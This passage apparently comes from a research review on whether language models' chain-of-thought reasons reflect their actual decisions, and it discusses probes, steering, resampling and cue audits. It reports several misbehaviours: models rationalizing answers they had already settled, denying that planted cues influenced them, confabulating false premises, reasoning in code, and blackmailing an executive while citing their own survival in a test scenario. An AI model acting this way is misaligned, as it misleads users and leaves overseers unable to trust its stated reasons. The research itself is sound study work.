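Inserted answers and false congratulations are unusual situations. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalization in replies to ordinary questions. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. The comparisons covered properties such as release dates, ages and locations. The models had to reason step by step before answering "yes" or "no". The right answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so a model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong once.

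One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" has no practical meaning for places on different continents, and answered "no". In 200 runs of each question, it answered "no" to the first 99 per cent of the time and to the second 63 per cent of the time. Someone who asked only the second question would see a split much like the one about the friend, and a sensible-looking argument for the wrong answer.

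The full test used 4,834 pairs, with ten replies to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, such as which of two books is shorter, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- The question it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

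For example, a model might be right ten times out of ten when the correct answer is "no" and four times out of ten when it is "yes". The difference is 60 percentage points, so the pair counts if the model also leans towards "no" on that type of question.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) | 3.25% |
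| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking for up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking for up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

The highest rate amounts to about 650 pairs and the lowest to two. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

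Another reason for caution about the low rates is that ambiguous questions could account for some or all of them. One of the researchers checked a sample of the pairs by hand and judged about 2 per cent of them ambiguous, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. Nine of the sixteen rates in the table are below 2 per cent. Ambiguity can't account for GPT-4o-mini's rate of 13.49 per cent, which also barely fell, to 12.81 per cent, when the researchers allowed the model to answer "N/A".

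More thinking didn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a slightly higher rate with the larger thinking budget than with the smaller one. On some questions, it said with the smaller budget that it lacked the information to answer, but with the larger budget it kept going until it had invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no".

Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern "implicit post-hoc rationalization". Although the reasoning comes before the answer on the page, they think the type of question already inclines the model towards "no", and the model then finds an argument for that answer. Probes on the model's activations give some support for this, and the next section covers that kind of evidence.

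They acknowledge that changing the order of a question may instead change which facts the model recalls, and that those facts may then determine the answer. In that case the reasoning would still produce the answer, but from bad information. To separate the two explanations, they looked at what changed between the replies in each unfaithful pair. Across the eight models with enough cases, a median of 18 per cent of pairs involved different arguments from the same facts, as in the salt flat example, which faulty recall can't explain. But in a median of 52 per cent, only the facts changed.

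Arcuschin and colleagues think the changed facts also look motivated, because the model gives the correct value in one reply and a wrong one in the other. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they selected pairs where the model does well on one question and badly on the other. We would expect such pairs to have right facts in one reply and wrong facts in the other whatever the cause. The model's consistent lean across a whole type of question is better evidence of rationalization.

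The lean is hardly a preference, since there is little reason to think Gemini 2.5 Flash values "no" as an answer to questions about latitude. The study therefore supports two readings together, that a quirk of wording tilts the answer and that the model writes reasons to fit. The friend's dilemma could be tested in a similar way by asking "Should I tell her?" in half the runs and "Should I keep quiet?" in the other half. If the model mostly answered "yes" to both, citing honesty the first time and kindness the second, it would be fitting its reasons to the word "yes".

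### Reasons before and after the decision

If a model invents reasons to suit its decisions, we might expect the reasons to differ depending on whether it writes them before or after deciding. Samway and colleagues tested both orders on their trolley problems and report that reasoning before the decision leans towards duties and rules, while explanations given afterwards lean towards consequences.

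The second half of that summary is more secure than the first. If every reason belongs to one group or the other, the averages given earlier mean that about 53 per cent of the reasons written beforehand appealed to consequences, compared with about 62 per cent of those written afterwards. The balance was therefore close to even when the reasons came first. It also depended heavily on the kind of dilemma (positive scores mean more appeals to consequences, negative scores more appeals to duties):

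| Dilemmas about | Reasons before | Reasons after |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Gender | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Social status | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Fitness | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The shift is in the same direction in all four rows, but reasons written first lean towards duties in only two of them. Samway and colleagues also tested six models trained to reason at length before answering, and five of them appealed to consequences more than comparable ordinary models that also reasoned first. Writing reasons before the decision therefore doesn't by itself make them favour duties.

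Samway and colleagues suggest that models that decide first rely on associations from training, such as a doctor having higher standing than a criminal, and then justify the choice by its consequences. In support of this, models that decided first saved the larger group less often, yet talked more about consequences. If their explanations described a concern for outcomes, we might expect them to save the larger group more often.

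But "consequences" in this study covers more than the number of lives, including years of life left, future contributions to society and even saving the strong. Suppose a model saves one doctor instead of five criminals and then cites the doctor's future contribution. The study counts this as a reason about consequences. It might accurately explain why the model favoured the doctor, even though the model gave it after choosing and many people would find it objectionable.

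To find out whether a model gives different reasons when it writes them before its decision rather than after, researchers would have to compare reasons for the same decision. For instance, they could collect every run in which the model saved the doctor and check whether the reasons written first differed from those written afterwards. Otherwise the reasons may differ only because they support different decisions.

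### Influences that the reasons leave out

Another way to catch a made-up reason is to put something in the prompt that sways the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, in a study that many later ones build on. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Turpin's team worded prompts in a way that biased the models' answers, and the models' explanations didn't reveal the source of the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to models that write a long chain of thought. They put hints about the answer in the prompt, and the models' reasoning often didn't mention them.

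A researcher might add "I'd be so relieved if I could just tell her" to the friend's case. Suppose "tell" then rises from 60 to 90 runs out of 100, and all 90 replies discuss honesty without mentioning the user's relief. We would know that about a third of those 90 answers depended on something the model left out of its reasons.

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave five families of models moral choices, such as whether to save five young people or six old ones. They asked each question without a cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with a matching cue favouring the other. The cues included a user's preference, a supposed survey and an appeal to what a thoughtful assistant would do. On average, a cue changed how often the models chose an option by 12 to 18 percentage points, depending on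 the set of questions.

Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. DeepSeek saved the six old people when there was no cue, but saved the young in six runs out of eight when a cue favoured the old. Among the cues with a statistically significant effect, 17.7 per cent backfired on the life-and-death choices and 10.5 per cent on questions about social bias.

The models often discussed the cues openly in their reasoning. When a cue backfired, they typically wrote about fairness or discrimination, as if correcting for an attempt to bias them. When the prompt contained examples of someone always saving the same group, they tended to treat the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. In these cases, the stated reason may well describe part of the real cause. For example, a model that writes about fairness after someone urges it to favour the old could be choosing the old less often because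 of fairness.

Blandfort and colleagues then asked two of the models, in a second message, whether anything had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. Across both models, in 78 per cent of the trials where a cue had significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice. The two models differed sharply on the life-and-death choices. GPT-5.2 responded this way in 83 per cent of its backfire trials. DeepSeek had only a few such trials, but in 92 per cent of them it said that the cue had affected its choice.

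A denial can also be true of a single run even when the cue has a real effect overall. Suppose a cue raises "tell" from 60 to 75 runs out of 100 and never pushes any run towards "keep quiet". Of the 75 runs that end in "tell", 60 would have ended that way without the cue. A model that always denied the cue's influence would be right in 80 per cent of those 75 runs, though it couldn't identify which ones. The audit shows that GPT-5.2's denials are a poor guide to how it responds to cues in general, but not that each denial is false.

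### A late reason can still be true

Researchers disagree on whether a reason written after the choice is unfaithful by definition. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) lists post-hoc reasoning as one of two main kinds of unfaithfulness, and defines it as steps that rationalize a predetermined answer instead of reflecting how the model decided. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) calls reasoning post-hoc if the model generates it after the conclusion is settled, and says such reasoning may still be faithful, though it has more ways to go wrong.

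The 2023 definition is better for deciding between the readings. If "post-hoc" already means "made up", showing that a reason came after the choice isn't enough to show that it is post-hoc, because someone must also prove that it was invented. People's explanations after the fact are often right, as when a driver who braked for a dog says so a few seconds later.

As a control in some runs of his guessing game, Shkolnikov gave the model both a secret choice and a reason for it at the start. When he later asked for an explanation, the model repeated the reason he had supplied instead of inventing a new one. So a model's later explanation can match an earlier reason, but here the model could read that reason in the conversation. In the friend's dilemma, nothing in the text records why "tell" was likely. To report why, the model would need some access to its own earlier state. A later section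 discusses whether models have enough of this access.

Without such access, a model might still name the right cause by luck, or because it is the obvious one. If most people who advise honesty do so because they care about trust, and the model leans towards "tell" because it learned that connection, then a stock paragraph about trust would be correct. Guessing would fail if the real cause were something no one would think to mention, such as the order of the options. Nobody in the stockings experiment mentioned the position of the pair, perhaps because it seemed an unlikely reason to prefer one.

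There is also some evidence that models tend to give false reasons on different questions from the ones they settle before reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared models' answers with and without a chain of thought. When the answer stays the same, researchers often suspect that the model had settled it beforehand. Unchanged answers came mostly on questions where the model's initial belief was strong, while unfaithful reasoning was more likely where that belief was weak. If the pattern extends to questions of value, we should trust the reasons least in a near-even split like the friend's, even though the model is less likely to have settled that answer in advance.

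To test a reason the model gives after its answer, a researcher can change the fact the reason mentions. Suppose the model answers "tell" and adds that the friend is bound to find out. The researcher could rewrite the prompt so that the friend will never find out. If the model then answers "tell" in 30 runs out of 100 instead of 60, its reason named something that affected the answer, even though the model wrote the reason afterward. If "tell" stays at 60, the friend's chances of finding out probably didn't affect the answer.

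## Whether the answer comes before the reasons or depends on them

Suppose a model spends four paragraphs weighing trust against hurt feelings, then advises the user to tell the friend. "Tell" may already have been the likely answer before the first paragraph, and different paragraphs might still have led to a different answer. Because both can be true at once, researchers test for each separately. They examine the model's activations before it starts to reason, and they alter the reasoning once it has begun.

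### Reading the answer in advance

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to spot anachronisms, check simple deductions, and judge whether statements about sport were plausible and whether social actions were acceptable. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at that colon, before the models had written any reasoning.

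They built a simple probe from 500 training questions of each kind. They averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe scores a new question by the cosine similarity between the question's activations and w. The researchers randomly assigned "yes" to option A or option B, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

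They measured the probe's success by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model answered "yes" than to a randomly chosen question it answered "no". An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Questions | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
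| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

The probe did worst on deduction, which is also where reasoning helped the models most overall. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent correct when it could reason first. The models probably worked out their answers to the deduction questions as they wrote.

The social questions are the closest to the friend's dilemma, and the probe was almost perfect on them. But they include items such as whether "keeping things clean" is appropriate, which hardly anyone would dispute, and AUC depends on how one-sided the model's answers to each question are. Suppose the model answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time to half the questions and 40 per cent of the time to the rest. Even a probe that gave the exact odds for every question would have an AUC of only 0.60, because the outcome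 of each run still depends on chance. If the odds were 99 to 1, the same probe would reach 0.99. So the models must have been nearly certain to give the same answer each time to almost all the social questions. The result tells us little about dilemmas that split 60/40, where no probe could reliably predict the verdict of a single run.

### Pushing the answer the other way

Cox and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every step after the prompt. To check whether any large disturbance would do the same, they also tried random vectors of equal length at right angles to w. Steering along w always changed more answers than the random vectors did. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of the work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports that over 50 per cent of answers flipped.

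That figure means little without the comparison with random vectors. A model too disrupted to work out an answer would guess, and guessing on a yes-or-no question flips half of all answers. The flip rate under strong random steering did level off at around 50 per cent. The gap between the two flip rates is better evidence, and it was widest in the larger Qwen and Gemma models because random vectors disturbed them less.

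When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often went wrong in one of two ways. In confabulation, the model invented a false premise that supported the new answer. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about sport, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Another, asked about "telling on people", equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable. In non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow. One model stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then answered that this was implausible.

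Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows reasoning ability, because the model has to pick a falsehood that fits, and that non-entailment shows the answer changing without help from the written reasoning. However, they had another model re-check a random sample of 200 of these replies, and its original labels included 47 confabulations, 40 cases of non-entailment and 108 replies in neither group. Those 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, which looks more like general damage.

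Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may just have made the word "yes" more likely. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer. Until someone does that, an answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning is weak evidence that an early commitment overrode the reasoning. In the friend's case, a vector that makes the word "tell" more likely would also produce an answer that doesn't follow from four paragraphs about kindness.

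The same study also ran a simpler test without steering. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with three dots. On the social questions, at most 2 per cent of answers changed. When they instead substituted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, between 10 and 38 per cent changed, depending on the model. On anachronisms, misleading reasoning changed more than half the answers in every model, although the early probe was almost perfect there. So the models usually had an answer before the reasoning and could reach it without the reasoning, but misleading reasoning could still change it.

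### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answer through the whole chain of thought in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions.

Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final answer at each point in its reasoning in three ways. They used a probe that could draw on all the activations so far, because ordinary linear probes on single tokens did barely better than chance. They also cut the reasoning off and made the model answer at once. And they showed the partial text to another model, the monitor, and asked whether the text indicated a final answer yet. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model is writing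 as though it were undecided when its answer is already predictable. They call this performative reasoning.

To measure it, they compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the answer became clear from the model's internals and from its written reasoning at about the same pace.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
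|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On recall questions, much of the reasoning came after the model had in effect settled on its answer. On the hard questions, DeepSeek-R1 seems to have worked out its answer as it reasoned, while GPT-OSS still showed about half the gap it had on easy questions.

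The researchers also looked at places where a model backtracks, reconsiders or announces a sudden realisation. These appeared almost exclusively in replies where the probe's estimate shifted a lot, which suggests that they reflect real uncertainty. But the results were inconsistent on whether the estimate shifted at the same point in the reply. If a model writes "Wait, would she even want to know?", this suggests its answer was open at some stage, though perhaps not at that sentence.

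Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar early signal when reasoning models had to decide whether to use a software tool. Probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the first word of reasoning. Steering often changed the decision, and the reasoning then tended to justify the new choice.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, got a different result with Qwen3-8B. The model read part of a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. A probe on its activations before it began reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.631, so the activations added almost nothing. The probe's AUC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three-quarters of the reasoning and rose to 0.976 only at the end.

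The last number is less informative than the flat stretch before it, because the model may already have stated its conclusion by that point. The probe could also detect early on what kind of situation the model faced, such as a factual error that needed correcting, and this signal faded as the decision emerged. In the friend's case, the model might recognise at once that honesty conflicts with kindness, but decide which matters more only as it writes. However, Mendi and Bent found a modest early signal of the decision in full-length conversations, so the late decision may be partly a result of the short excerpts they used.

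Cox and colleagues do not report comparing their probes with a classifier trained only on the text. On the social questions, such a classifier might have done well by detecting words that usually describe bad behaviour.

### An early answer can also be a preference

A model that already has a preference before putting it into words would also settle on its answer early. The reasons it writes afterwards could describe that preference correctly, so an early answer doesn't prove rationalization.

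If a model's answer can be predicted before it gives its reasons, that is evidence mainly against the construction reading, which holds that no preference is settled until the model gives its reasons. It doesn't show whether the answer comes from competing preferences, rationalization or even confusion, because a model that habitually chose the first option would also give predictable answers.

Cox and colleagues give one hint about what their probe found by converting the direction w into the words it makes most likely. The social direction produced a good deal of gibberish, but also "harmless" and "favourably" on one side and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" on the other. It seems to carry a general idea of approval, which is roughly what a preference would need, but it could equally be the model's knowledge of what other people approve of.

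To tell the readings apart, a researcher needs a measure of what the model values that doesn't come from the friend's question. They could train a probe to predict which option the model favours in unrelated choices, such as between jobs or gifts, then apply it to the friend's question before the model reasons. They could then change one part of the prompt at a time and check whether the probe's output changes with the odds that the model answers "tell".

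| Change to the prompt | An existing preference decides | A wish to agree with the user decides | Option order decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The friend has asked for the truth | Signal and odds both rise | Little change | Little change |
| The user says they'd be relieved to tell her | Little change | Odds rise, signal for "tell" doesn't | Little change |
| "Keep quiet" comes first | Little change | Little change | Odds fall, signal doesn't |

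The researcher could then steer the model along the value direction while it reads the options, and stop steering before it writes anything. The direction would be a good candidate for a preference if this changed the model's choices about jobs as well as its choice about the friend, but not if it only made "tell" more likely. The middle column is the hardest to interpret because a strong tendency to please the user is arguably also a preference, though not the preference for honesty that the model's reasons describe.

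### The case that the reasons make the choice

The construction reading is based on the fact that all 100 runs share the same state at the end of the prompt. If one reason-first run ends in "tell" and another in "keep quiet", the text written between the prompt and the answer made the difference.

A defender can go further and argue that a prompt that elicits different arguments will change the overall 60 per cent, and that no version of the prompt is better than the others at showing what the model wanted all along. Asking which answer the model preferred before it reasoned would be like asking how a jury would have voted before it heard the case. On this view, the model forms its choice as it writes the reasons, so they neither report an existing preference nor hide the lack of one.

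One reply to the construction reading is that the model may already have a leaning that affects which arguments it writes. If it mentions trust first in 60 runs out of 100, that tendency existed before it began writing and could reflect a leaning towards honesty. For the construction reading to hold, the answer must depend on the reasons, and the reasons must be either free of any earlier leaning or strong enough to overrule it. We can test this by giving the model an equally good argument for the other side and seeing whether it follows that argument or returns to its original answer.

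### Asking for the reasons first

If a model's reasons help determine its choice, asking for them first should sometimes change that choice. Cai, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a study of attitudes to affordable housing. Three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters answered as imaginary Americans who each had a political party and a housing situation. They rated their support for one housing development close to home and one farther away, and said how they would vote on each.

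The researchers prepared 90 sets of matching prompts. Each set asked the model for its choice in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice. Each set had four questions, which gave 360 comparisons between the choice-only format and each of the other two.

| Model | Same choice, choice first | Same choice, reasons first | Average change, reasons first |
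|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 96.4% | 79.4% | −0.161 |
| Phi-4 14B | 79.4% | 70.3% | −0.011 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 64.7% | −0.356 |

The average change is in points on a four-point scale, and negative numbers mean less support. When the reasons came first, between a fifth and a third of the choices differed from the direct ones.

Some of these differences would have occurred anyway, because each answer came from a separate random run. The choice-first column gives a rough estimate of how many, since an explanation written after a choice can't change it. By that estimate, putting the reasons first accounts for about 34 percentage points of disagreement in Gemma and 17 in Qwen, but only 9 in Phi. Phi's changes were also split almost evenly between less support (15.3 per cent) and more support (14.4 per cent), while Gemma's were mostly in one direction.

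That one-way shift is some evidence against the idea that models build each choice from scratch, because it suggests that asking for reasons consistently makes certain considerations more prominent. All three models mentioned distance more often when they explained first, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Perhaps Gemma had a stable tendency to count nearness against a project, and the request for reasons strengthened its effect. Cai and colleagues warn that the study doesn't show that the content of the explanations caused the changes. The models were also guessing what a given kind of person would say, so a changed choice may not reflect a change in the models' own preferences.

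*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) comes closer to testing a model's own values by studying cases where models act against their own moral judgment. In some runs the model first thought about what was at stake, and in others it first did a non-moral task of the same length. Thinking about the stakes brought the model's actions closer to its judgment than the other task did. Llama-3.1 acted against its judgment about 30 per cent as often after moral deliberation as after the non-moral task. For OLMo-3 the figure was about 72 per cent, but it rarely finished reasoning within the 512-token limit. These proportions were nearly the same when the researchers removed the pressure to do wrong.

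This is some of the best evidence that reasons affect value-laden choices, because it compares moral reasoning with other text of the same length. The moral reasoning moved the models towards a judgment they already gave when asked, which suggests that it helped them apply an existing leaning. We would have less reason to expect a shift in that direction if the models were constructing their choices from scratch.

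*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that models construct their answers from their reasons. It sorted models' moral explanations by Kohlberg's stages, a scale that runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles, and compared them with the models' choices in six dilemmas. Whatever the stage of the explanation, nearly every model broke a rule in three dilemmas, including the trolley problem, and nearly every model kept to the rules in one about a doctor. But all the explanations fell into the top two stages, so there was little variation in stage to compare with the choices. A stage also describes a style of argument, so a model could reason at the same stage about trust and about kindness and reach opposite verdicts.

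### Resampling the reasons

Researchers can test which reasons affect the answer by cutting the reasoning off at a sentence, letting the model continue from there many times, and comparing the answers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) did this in a test where a model acting as an email agent can blackmail an executive. The models sometimes wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Taken at face value, this sentence expresses a preference for self-preservation that leads to blackmail.

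The researchers took 20 chains of thought from each of four models, all of which ended in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. They then compared the outcomes when the original sentence was present with the outcomes when the model wrote something different in its place. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of odds are identical:

importance = Σₐ p′(a) ln( p′(a) / p(a) )

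Here p(a) is the probability of outcome a with the sentence, and p′(a) the probability without it.

The model may repeat a point two lines after it is removed, so the researchers kept intervening until the idea no longer appeared, and counted the attempts. Self-preservation was the easiest kind of content to remove, typically taking one to four attempts. Removing it from the whole chain of thought hardly changed the outcomes; its importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. In the friend's case, a change of that size would move "tell" from 60 per cent to between 56 and 58. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a decision to email the executive about his affair, had more effect.

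Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival are more like rationalizations than causes, and that this result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second goes beyond what the method can show, because resampling removes a sentence and leaves the model's activations from the prompt in place. If a leaning towards self-preservation produced both the sentence and the plan, deleting the sentence would change little.

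The same study examined decisions that split almost evenly. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. The researchers chose eight prompts with variable answers, on which the model said yes 46.3 per cent of the time on average. For each they generated 500 chains of thought, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. The effect of a group is the average change in the chance of "yes" once the model has written a sentence of that kind:

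effect = average of [ P(yes, after the sentence) − P(yes, before it) ]

Similar sentences had similar effects from one run to the next. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified made "no" more likely, and sentences mentioning a skill unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. This is good evidence that reasons can help produce a choice when the possible answers are about equally likely. If the friend's dilemma works in the same way, a sentence about trust would make "tell" more likely in any run where it appeared.

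But the candidate's name affected which sentences the model wrote. Names that suggested a Black woman or a White man led to different remarks about the same résumé, though the model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. So the stated reasons influenced the decision, but something the model didn't state had influenced those reasons. Macar and colleagues found the same in hint experiments. When they copied reasoning from a prompt that contained a hint into one that didn't, the hinted answer gradually became more likely as they copied more sentences. They call this nudged reasoning.

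### Edits the model wouldn't write itself

The effect of replacing a reason depends heavily on where the replacement comes from. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had almost no effect. They then had the model write candidate sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

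The model tended to ignore or overwrite sentences that didn't fit what came before. For example, a researcher might insert "Kindness is all that matters" after the model has written three sentences about trust. If the model still answers "tell", we might conclude that its reasons have no influence, when it only ignored a sentence it wouldn't have written. Studies that edit a model's reasoning may therefore underestimate how much reasons matter. This includes the study by Cox and colleagues, which used misleading reasoning, although its edits were small and matched each model's style.

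### Steps that do no work

Even where reasoning as a whole affects the answer, many of its steps may not. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates how much each step contributes to the final answer in eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. It calls steps decorative if they look useful but have almost no effect. In Kimi-K2.6, over 30 per cent of the steps on a set of mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance.

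A reasoning step can matter even if deleting it alone changes nothing. If the model gives five versions of the argument from trust, deleting any one may have no effect because the other four make the same point, but deleting all five might change the verdict. This is why Macar and colleagues remove an idea from the whole text. A measure based on the answer's probability also can't detect a step's contribution when the model is already almost certain of its answer. Mendi and Bent had this problem with their decisions, where such a measure was zero whether the reasoning was present, absent or corrupted.

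### Why researchers need filler text

Removing a model's reasons can also make them seem more influential than they are. Mendi and Bent found that 27.7 per cent of their model's decisions changed when they removed half of its reasoning, but 40.3 per cent changed when they replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. The first result therefore may not show that the decisions depended on the missing half.

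The explanation is that, when asked to decide without reasoning, the model spoke up in nearly every case, including 98.9 per cent of those where it should have stayed silent. Any disruption to its reasoning pushed it back towards speaking up, whatever the reasoning contained. The effect of the reasoning's content is therefore closer to the difference between the two figures, 12.6 percentage points, which is well beyond chance but about half of what the simple cut suggested.

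The friend's dilemma needs the same control. Suppose the model answers "tell" 90 per cent of the time after writing about trust, and 50 per cent of the time with the reasons deleted. The 40-point drop might mean only that the model behaves differently when it can't reason. A researcher should also try replacing the reasons with irrelevant text of the same length, and with reasons about kindness that the model itself might have written. If the model answers "tell" 50 per cent of the time after the irrelevant text and 15 per cent after the reasons about kindness, the content of the reasons strongly affects the answer. If the rate is 90 per cent after both, the answer depends on having some text there, but not on what the text is about.

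Using filler of equal length matters less when removing the reasons doesn't change the answer. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasons with just three dots rather than filler of equal length. A format effect would have raised their figures, but on the social questions those figures were close to zero.

### Models trained to rationalize

We can check these measures on models we know are rationalizing. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think to have particular bad reasoning habits, then tested whether their measures could tell the copies apart. They used three kinds of puzzle that a similar model could rarely solve without reasoning, such as counting the working days between dates.

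| Trained habit | How they produced it | Measure that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalizing | The prompt gave the right answer, and the model wrote reasoning for it | Necessity: remove the reasoning |
| Reasoning in code | The training texts replaced numbers and key words using a fixed codebook | Paraphrasability: reword the reasoning |
| Reasoning silently | The training texts reasoned about an unrelated puzzle, then gave the right answer | Substantivity: swap in irrelevant reasoning |

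Necessity compares the probability of the answer after the model's own reasoning, p, with its probability when the model must answer without reasoning, q:

Necessity = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q)

If p and q are both 0.9, the score is 0 and the reasoning was unnecessary. If p is still 0.9 but q is 0.2, the score is 0.88. This score separated the rationalizing model from its healthy counterpart more clearly as training went on. No firm prediction was made about how rationalizing would affect the other two measures.

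The test is fairly easy because the prompt still contained the right answer after the researchers removed the reasoning, so the model could copy it. A model that rationalizes in ordinary use would have no answer to copy, and its answer would come from a bias or an accident of wording. A low Necessity score also doesn't mean that the reasons are false. If a settled preference for honesty made "tell" 90 per cent likely with or without reasoning, Necessity would be zero, but a paragraph about honesty would still be an accurate explanation.

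The score can mislead in the other direction when the model's answers are split. Suppose the model answers "tell" 60 per cent of the time without reasoning, and 95 per cent of the time after a set of reasons. Necessity is then 0.82, almost as high as for a puzzle the model couldn't solve without reasoning. But the model already leaned towards "tell", and the reasons may only have confirmed that leaning.

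### From quiz questions to values, and from open models to the frontier

Most of the evidence that models settle on an answer before giving reasons comes from questions with a correct answer. A model that settles a recall question at once probably learned the fact in training. There is no such fact to recall about whether to tell a friend a painful truth. The study by Cox and colleagues does include social questions, but its results mostly show that models settle early on an answer where people broadly agree.

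The résumé decisions are a better comparison for dilemmas than the hard science questions, because they split almost evenly and have no answer key. Reasoning helps on the science questions because it brings the model closer to the right answer. In a dilemma, more reasoning may lead the model to either side without making that side more correct. The reasons mattered in the résumé decisions, but that evidence comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, on eight prompts chosen because its answers varied.

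It is also unclear how these findings apply to the frontier models of 2026. Boppana and colleagues found that the answer to the same recall questions could be read earlier in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, so a frontier model may often have its answer before it writes. But intensive training in reasoning might make models rely more on what they write. Cox and colleagues tried their method on one model trained that way, GPT-OSS 20B. Their probes did considerably worse than before on every kind of question except anachronisms, and steering changed hardly more answers than random vectors did. The tool-calling study successfully steered two other reasoning models, so whether steering works may depend on the model, the task or the steering method.

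Outside researchers can't settle whether a closed model's answer depends on its reasons, because probing and steering require access to the activations, and resampling requires access to the full chain of thought. They can still compare the answers a model gives when asked for its reasons first with those it gives when asked for them afterward, and count how often the answer changes. A change means that something about writing the reasons first affected the answer. If the answer stays the same, they still won't know whether a preference or something else had already determined it.

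## Whether models can report what drives their choices

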